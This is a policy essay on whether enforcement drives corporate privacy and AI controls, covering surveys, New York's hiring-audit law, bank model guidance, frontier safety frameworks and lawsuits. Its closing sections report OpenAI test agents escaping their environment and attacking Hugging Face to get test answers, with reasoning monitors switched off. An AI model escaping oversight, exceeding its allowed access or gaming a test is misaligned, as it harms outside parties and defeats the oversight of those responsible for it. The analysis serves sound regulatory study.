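In 2011 the Berkeley professors Bamberger and Mulligan published *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the first sustained study since 1994 of how American companies manage privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field, at nine companies according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. They then extended the project to Europe, and *Privacy in Europe* (2013) describes more than sixty interviews in all. The interviews covered how each company defined privacy, how it organized the work and which forces had shaped both. Bamberger and Mulligan picked companies that others look to for best practice, and warned that the answers would not generalize to companies at large.

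American companies moved privacy from neglected middle managers to senior officers with access to the board. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this to a more active FTC, state laws on data breaches, European rules on data transfers, campaigners, the press and the growth of a privacy profession. The officers described particular privacy statutes as playing a limited role. "The law in privacy will only get you so far," one of them said. All of them mentioned consumer expectations.

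Breach notification laws require a company to tell customers when it loses their data. In Computerwoche's interview *IBM exec on breach notification, data security*, IBM's chief privacy officer said that these laws and the globalization of business were forcing American companies to pay more attention to the risks of holding personal data. But a breach law can have this effect even if no agency brings a case, because the announcement is embarrassing. This part of the finding therefore supports compulsory disclosure more than enforcement.

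The FTC's influence depended on the vagueness of its legal standard. Executives could not look up what counted as an unfair use of data, so they relied on the privacy officer to predict what regulators and customers would object to. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful program and added, "you tell us what that means". This discretion let officers build privacy reviews into product design. Both scholars signed a court brief, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Law Profs Say Government Has Power to Demand Companies Protect Consumer Data*, which likewise argues that the agency's broad discretion "spurs companies to hire" specialists, who then develop better practices.

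Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, drew on more than 100 interviews in five countries. According to Penguin's summary (2024), companies had the strongest practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended toward routine compliance. This supports the view that general laws with an active enforcer do more than detailed statutes, though the five countries differ in many other ways.

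Yahoo, one of Bamberger and Mulligan's own examples, changed how it handled government demands for data without an enforcement action. In 2004 it gave the Chinese government information that led to a journalist's imprisonment, and members of Congress, campaigners and private plaintiffs attacked the company. Several years later it fought the National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources.

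Interviews like these can uncover a mechanism but are poor at measuring its size. The companies were large and cared about their reputations, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary companies. An older survey of privacy and security staff, *How IT and Infosec Value Privacy*, is unusual in explicitly mentioning enforcement actions. It found that they were rare, but staff at companies that had been through one rated privacy spending as highly important. This is evidence of specific deterrence, at least as reported by staff.

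### How far privacy resembles AI

The same people often handle both privacy and AI governance. In an earlier IAPP survey, 57 percent of privacy departments had taken responsibility for AI governance. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites another survey in which more than half of those designing an approach to AI were building on their privacy program, and more than 40 percent used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Lawyers who already read FTC privacy orders will probably read the agency's AI orders too.

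These pressures are weaker for AI than for privacy and data security, though. Solove and Hartzog had 154 FTC privacy complaints to review by 2014, many times the number of AI settlements with ordinary companies so far. A company can recognize a data breach and must announce it, whereas a lender may never learn that its model is biased. The mechanism Bamberger and Mulligan describe also depends on a regulator that might apply a general law to something new. The current FTC has set aside the Rytr order and used unfairness claims sparingly, which leaves companies' AI staff with less uncertainty to interpret, and so less of the authority that privacy officers once gained from it.

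### Surveys of AI governance

IAPP surveyed over 670 professionals in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024, according to Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, produced with the AI governance software company Credo AI, found that 77 percent of organizations were working on AI governance. IAPP attributes this work to legislation, regulations, standards and "sociotechnical pressures", which could include pressure from customers, the press or a failed product. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports that 49 percent of participants saw a poor understanding of compliance obligations in their organization, and companies that don't know what the law requires are unlikely to be copying the terms of consent orders.

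A second survey, described in IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, put 74 questions to the association's members between April and June 2025, and more than 600 people replied. The questions covered how far organizations had got in building governance programs and how they had built them, but not why.

Stanford University and the consulting firm McKinsey came closer to asking about motives when they surveyed business leaders in several regions, excluding China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results. MUFG (2026) reports that the survey had nearly 500 respondents and that fieldwork began in December 2025. Respondents said which rules influenced their decisions on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. The last column below is not part of the survey.

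| Influence | 2024 | 2025 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% | European data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% | European Commission and national authorities |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard | Not asked | 36% | Nobody; adoption is voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not asked | 33% | Nobody; adoption is voluntary |
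| US executive order on AI | 19% | 21% | Mainly directs federal agencies |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% | Nobody |
| None of these | 17% | 12% | |

None of the survey's options is a law that the FTC, the SEC or a state attorney general enforces against companies. Someone whose company began testing its lending model because of the Earnest settlement would have had to choose "other", which 4 percent did, or "none of these". The survey therefore can't show that American cases matter little. It does show that about a third of companies say voluntary standards influence them. The GDPR ranked first, which fits the theory that enforcement drives controls, since European authorities fine companies under it, but fits equally well the theory that companies obey a detailed statute. The small changes between years may be due to chance, since a figure can easily move by five or six points when only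 about 500 people answer.

A question about risks gives a better comparison of motives.

| Risk | Considered it relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated it, 2025 | Actively mitigated it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 53% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 50% |
| Organizational reputation | 37% | 29% | 31% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 29% |

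Companies rank product failures above regulators as a reason for their AI controls, and regulators well above reputation. These categories overlap. For example, the FTC took action against Workado over an inaccurate product. But work on inaccuracy also grew much faster than work on compliance, which suggests that companies were mostly reacting to problems with their own use of AI.

The fall in work on fairness fits the enforcement theory better, because it came in the year when American agencies abandoned claims over unintentional discrimination. But the survey covers several regions, and the published figures don't show whether the fall was larger in the United States.

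Respondents also rated their companies' responsible AI practices on a four-point scale, and the North American average rose only from 2.1 to 2.2, the smallest gain of any region. Most of the cases described so far are American, so if cases were the main driver, North American companies should have improved faster. However, self-ratings are a crude measure, and the federal retreat may have slowed these companies down.

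### Studies of AI staff

Academic researchers have mostly interviewed the people who build AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025, 106 of which used interviews. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. The review identified four arguments that staff thought would win more support from their managers: making the work easier, protecting long-term profit and reputation, meeting customers' demands, and complying with current or future regulation. The list includes regulation separately from customers and reputation, but it does not distinguish enforcement from regulation.

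Many of the studies found that companies wrote policies and created jobs because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it. This is evidence against the idea that companies wait for enforcement cases before acting. But a future law may worry a company only if it expects someone to enforce that law, and none of the studies seems designed to test this.

Some studies found clearer evidence of other causes. Early studies found that teams often tested for bias only after a public incident, and one company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Work on explaining models' decisions gained support when customers asked for it. European staff often said they had learned about these issues through the GDPR, while American and British staff more often cited company policy and public debate. Those accounts don't mention FTC cases, but that may only reflect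 whom the researchers talked to. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have mostly talked to engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists, and seldom to the lawyers and compliance officers who would read the orders.

Companies in finance, hiring and healthcare are already subject to discrimination and privacy laws, so their AI controls should reflect legal pressure. The studies found that these companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which companies set up committees and produce paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing the product. A survey that counts policies would record this as progress. In Stanford's survey, the share of organizations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent, but the drop doesn't show how many of the new policies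 limit anything.

Controls can also begin with individual employees. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who use generative AI, about 80 percent had adopted at least one responsible practice, although their responsibilities were unclear and they had few incentives. The second most common practice, at 42.6 percent, was training, which isn't an AI control. But some organizations later made their employees' practices into required evaluation tools or formal reviews, with no sign that a legal case had prompted them.

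Very little of this research covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which may differ from the companies studied so far because they move fast and the stakes are high.

### What companies tell investors

Annual reports and listing documents are a second kind of self-report. Companies must use them to tell investors about the main risks to their business. Lying in these documents is legally risky, which makes them more reliable in one respect than an anonymous survey. But leaving out a risk is also legally risky, so lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong. A warning like Upstart's about AI-washing cases is therefore weak evidence of how much enforcement worries the company.

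Frontier AI developers have only begun to produce securities filings. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC for a proposed public sale of shares. Two weeks later, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), a journalist's assessment rather than the company's, described the government's power to shut the company down as a risk to the sale. That power came from export controls, which the government uses for national security, rather than from consumer protection law. A company's own list of risks would explain what could hurt its share price, but it might not identify which risk had led the company to add a test or a product limit.

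### The interests behind the answers

Compliance staff benefit when their employers fear regulators. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI staff often cite legal risk to win support from coworkers, and these staff may well give researchers the same explanation. Lawyers can benefit from this fear too. At a Privacy + Security Academy session, in-house and outside counsel offered to teach companies how to get from an FTC enforcement action to "proactive privacy practices", a service that is worth more when companies fear enforcement.

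Senior executives have an incentive to say their company acted on principle, because that makes it look better. The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study described their approach with words such as "integrity" and "responsibility". They may have meant it, but few would tell a researcher that they acted only because the FTC had sent a demand.

Sponsors also benefit from particular results. Credo AI and McKinsey sell help with AI governance. IAPP sells training and certification, and a third of the respondents to its earlier survey named a lack of those as a problem. IAPP's *A View from DC* called investment in AI governance a "pragmatic requirement for market entry". Such sponsors benefit when companies feel pressure of any kind, and they have little reason to find out whether it came from a statute, a customer or a case. Reports often merge these sources of pressure. *The Chief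 Privacy Officer's New Priorities*, from the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, lists "state-level enforcement" among privacy officers' concerns but then describes state legislatures passing rules.

A better survey would ask about one control at a time. For example, it could ask a company that tests its hiring software for bias when the testing began and whether it followed a case against the company, a case against a competitor, a new statute, a customer's contract or an embarrassing failure. Researchers could then check the dates against public records and compare the lawyers' answers with those of the engineers who do the testing.

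## Controls without enforcement and rules without enforcement

If companies build AI controls because of enforcement cases, a rule that nobody enforces should change little, and companies that face no cases should build few controls. New York City's law on hiring software tests the first prediction. Banks and the developers of the most capable AI models test the second, because both built controls mostly without lawsuits or fines forcing them to.

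### What New York employers published

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares each tool's selection rates by race and sex, using the same ratio as the four-fifths test. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

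For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

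These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders can't check those claims.

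Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results, probably because a bad ratio on a public website would help the EEOC or a rejected applicant sue. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case could cost much more. If that explanation is right, fear of enforcement under one law reduced compliance with another. Because some audits went unposted, the share of employers with posted audits also understates the share that tested their tools.

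The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Applicants who didn't state their race or sex may explain part of the gap. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 400 applicants left the question blank. If those were 200 men and 200 women, and the tool selected 120 of the men and 60 of the women, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide such failures.

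For tools that score candidates, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median. That comparison is of little use to an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent, because men and women could score above the median equally often while men took nearly all the top places.

The law did affect some companies. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This limited the use of AI, but applicants benefit only if the people who replace the software are less biased, and nobody audits those people's decisions.

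### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller audited. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and those who did know might not have been able to reach the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

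The department also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the department had not checked any employers that posted nothing.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department replied that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, which was probably the most important recommendation.

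The department has changed since then. Its commissioner is now Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. There doesn't appear to be a public case under the hiring law yet. If one is brought, repeating the student search before and after it would be a good test of general deterrence, because only the enforcement would have changed.

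So far the New York evidence fits the view that rules need enforcement, but the support is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so it would probably have produced few audits even with active enforcement.

### Bank model risk management

Banks have used statistical models for decades to approve loans, price assets and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. Three practices from the guidance are now among the most developed AI controls in any industry.

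Validation means checking that a model does what its users think it does. For a model that predicts loan defaults, validators first check whether the method and data make sense, such as whether a model trained on homeowners' data works for renters. After launch, they check whether applicants still resemble the training data and compare predictions with results. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 3 percent chance of default and 6 percent defaulted, the bank is lending based on estimates that are too low.

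Independent reviewers do this checking. They didn't build the model, and their pay doesn't depend on its approval. They need enough expertise to find faults and enough authority to get them fixed. The model inventory lists every model the bank uses, with its purpose, owner, limitations and last validation date. Without it, the bank can't tell which models nobody has reviewed.

Bank examiners could privately criticize a bank over these practices, so few bankers would have treated the guidance as optional. Examiners' findings are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many banks met the standard. However, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the guidance. Massachusetts later required Earnest to keep an inventory of its lending models, a control that large banks already had.

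On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC also said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative AI or AI agents.

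Banks had fifteen years of pressure from examiners and now have much less. It's too early to know whether they will keep their validation teams because the practice has become part of how they run their business, or shrink them because it depended on the examiners.

### Safety frameworks before any law

Frontier developers had no examiners when they published their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and to add safeguards when a model comes close to having them. California's law on frontier developers did not take effect until 2026.

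At least one of these policies led to controls that outsiders could observe. Without an order from any agency, Anthropic added filters against biological weapons requests and tightened security for the model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its policy.

The companies were still under some government pressure. Several had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, the same month the press reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. Lawmakers in several countries were discussing AI statutes, and publishing a company policy is a good way to influence legislation. The companies also employed many people who were worried about these risks.

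A company can change its internal commitments without outside approval. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If the same testing terms had been in a consent order, OpenAI would have needed the agency's agreement to change them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Private plaintiffs can sue under many of the laws that federal agencies have stopped enforcing. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four others over 40 joined the case, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

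On May 16, 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) granted preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action, which let the plaintiffs notify other applicants and invite them to join. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had told agencies to stop pursuing cases based on unequal effects. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

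Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the case. Since they couldn't know whether an employer had switched on Workday's AI features, an outside administrator was to check. The day before the deadline, the judge ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little. The case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026).

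No public evidence shows that the lawsuit has made Workday or its customers adopt any controls, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The lawsuit could reach further than New York's law, which binds employers but not the companies that build their software. If Workday had to change its product, every employer using it would get the change, much as YouTube's settlement changed the rules for thousands of creators.

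### Shareholder lawsuits and insurers

Shareholders sue over AI far more often than the SEC does. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counts 7 AI-related shareholder class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 cases made up 13 percent of the main category of securities class actions but 73 percent of the losses in market value, measured by how far share prices fell when the alleged truth came out. These losses are much larger than what a company would pay to settle, and two of the lawsuits account for most of the broader of Cornerstone's two loss measures.

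Only three of the 15 lawsuits in 2026 concerned how a company uses AI. Seven concerned AI development and five concerned data centers, with some overlap, so many are about whether executives oversold an investment boom. Like the SEC's cases, these lawsuits put pressure on what companies say. Jennings and colleagues counted shareholder lawsuits together with SEC cases when they found that competitors became more cautious in their accounts, which is some reason to think private suits can substitute for public ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether the AI lawsuits led companies to verify their claims.

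Insurers can affect a company's AI controls by refusing to cover AI, which leaves the company to bear the loss, or by making coverage depend on testing. Refusals are easier to find. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives a company some reason to be careful but doesn't specify which controls to adopt. Munich Re has taken the second approach since 2018. It sells policies that pay out if an AI system performs worse than promised, and it examines the system before setting a price. This is a small specialist market, and there is little sign that ordinary business policies require anyone to test a model.

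### Did companies stop testing for bias?

The EEOC and CFPB dropped unequal-effects claims in 2025. If fear of federal cases had kept companies testing for bias, they should have tested less afterward, but nobody appears to have measured whether they did. The best evidence that they did is weak. Testing firms claimed in their lawsuit against the CFPB that they had lost business, and Stanford's survey showed a fall in fairness work.

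The retreat also removed less pressure on employers than it seemed to. Seyfarth notes that even before the 2025 order, the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI. (Seyfarth evidently doesn't count the iTutorGroup case, which involved a simple age limit.) An employer that tested its hiring software in 2024 was therefore responding to guidance, the chance of a private lawsuit or its own policy, and only the guidance disappeared.

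State and local rules may have kept others testing. New York's audit requirement still applies. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, which took effect on October 1, 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, according to Cooley's *AI in the Workplace* (2025). Colorado's law would have added more requirements, but a federal judge halted its enforcement in April 2026 and the state replaced it in May with narrower requirements, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

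New York's posted audits could help settle the question. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data up to November 2024, so a new search could show whether employers now post fewer audits. They might instead post more. If employers had been hiding bad audits from the EEOC, they have less reason to do so now, unless lawsuits like Mobley's worry them just as much.

### Substitutes for enforcement

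| Source of pressure | Who checks the company | Who mainly loses if the AI fails | Controls it can be shown to have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | City agency, mostly after complaints | Job applicants | 116 published audits by late 2024; some employers avoided the tools |
| Bank model guidance | Examiners, regularly until 2026 | The bank | Validation, independent review and inventories |
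| Voluntary safety frameworks | Mainly the developer itself | The public | Tests for dangerous abilities; extra safeguards on some models |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Job applicants | None publicly known |
| Securities class actions | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Shareholders | None publicly known |
| Insurers | The insurer, if it makes testing a condition | The company and the insurer | Checks by a few specialist insurers |

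Banks and frontier developers built some of the most thorough AI controls without enforcement cases. Such cases also don't guarantee adequate controls, since Facebook, Twitter and Rite Aid broke orders they were already under. Supervision looks like the best substitute for enforcement. Bank examiners and the reviewer of Meta's housing advertisements regularly returned to check results, while New York's agency waited for complaints from people who had no way of knowing what to complain about.

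Banks would probably have done some of this anyway. A bank that doesn't validate its default model loses money, whereas an employer with a biased hiring tool may lose nothing, because the harm falls on people it never hires. This may also be why so many more companies in Stanford's survey worked on inaccuracy than on fairness. Self-interest can prompt many of the needed controls when a company's mistakes hurt the company itself. When they hurt other people, somebody outside the company has to make them expensive for the company, and an enforcement agency is one of the few bodies that can do that for people who don't know they have been harmed.

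## Cases against the developers of the most advanced models

Frontier developers wrote their first safety frameworks before anyone sued them over safety. In 2026, states began suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June and eight other states in October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. California sued in November over experiments in which OpenAI had lost control of its AI agents. OpenAI had already changed how it tested its models by then, which matters in judging what the cases achieved.

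### The 2025 restructuring agreement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have objected because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after prompting from both states. It instead put a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the nonprofit's control.

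OpenAI signed its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) on October 27, 2025. Most of the safety terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors that oversees the safety of OpenAI's model development and releases. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe all its meetings. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

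Senior people from the corporation must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission and give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would resolve any dispute.

The agreement leaves the details of safety work to OpenAI. It does not specify how the company must isolate or monitor models during tests, sets no penalty for a breach, and does not expressly require OpenAI to report security incidents. The closest provision is a promise of "timely information about its operations" before the regular meetings. The state can charge OpenAI for outside experts, but only to review transactions such as a change of control.

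This was not an enforcement action, because neither state accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The states had leverage because they could object to something OpenAI wanted to do. They mostly preserved an existing control, as the committee had held its powers since September 2024. But OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight role, so the states probably saved the committee's independence, if not the committee itself.

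There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, cites Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had delayed other models. Nobody has published the dates or reasons, so the delays can't be attributed to the agreement.

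The coalition also found weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so after ten months. OpenAI has also not said whether the committee knew about the problems that led to the events of July 2026.

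### The Hugging Face incident and California's frontier law

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

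California already had a law for frontier developers, Senate Bill 53, but state officials said the hack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires reports only for four kinds of "critical safety incident." A developer must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

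| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or alters or steals them, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No known deaths and no sign of damage on the scale required |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
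| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Hugging Face attack fits the descriptions of an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control, but it falls far short of the required scale.

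The state's best argument for requiring a report was the rule on deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability rather than trying to provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the agents' conduct materially increased the chance of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. That is hard to show from an attack on one company, even though the same behavior could be far more dangerous in a hospital or power grid.

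Legislators narrowed the law before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law firm O'Melveny puts the final maximum at $1 million per violation. The fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

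The reporting rule therefore works poorly for near misses. Officials could learn from a loss of control that hurts nobody, but a developer usually has to report one only after someone has been hurt. The law requires yearly recommendations, beginning by January 1, 2027, on updating its definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

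State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, and then signing this one. Mission Local reports that the earlier bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors. It also reports that SB 53 did not cover later discoveries that models from Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems, or that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

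*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the law's general approach. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives officials ways to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report nevertheless says California will need to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, which did not happen in this case.

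### Why the state used older laws

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use internally. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow the framework. California could in principle have enforced these duties against OpenAI without treating the hack as a reportable incident.

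But the company decides what its framework promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The main policy covers models used inside the company, while the newer one largely covers models released to outsiders. The newer one also says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from third parties, whereas the main policy commits it to working with them on testing.

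If that comparison is right, OpenAI could break an important promise in its main policy without violating SB 53. A law that penalizes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI may also have had other reasons for writing a second document, since a text for regulators does not have to repeat everything in an internal policy.

The law's false-statement rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An earlier dispute also showed how easily a company can contest an alleged violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was its first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The state does not appear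 to have brought a case.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and has no catastrophic-risk threshold, so the state can challenge a misleading statement about ordinary test security as well as one about mass casualties. Public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares, and it suits cases in which the victims include outsiders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, the company was a victim whether or not anyone there had relied on OpenAI's safety statements.

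### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the corporation it controls, in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment.

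In the complaint's deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately leaving out or removing protections that its released models have. The state also says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one alleged failure concerned the continuous, robust monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for.

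OpenAI's admissions support the monitoring allegation. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has acknowledged it was not running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on the tests involved in the incident. The coalition also reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop them. After a related server crash on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later.

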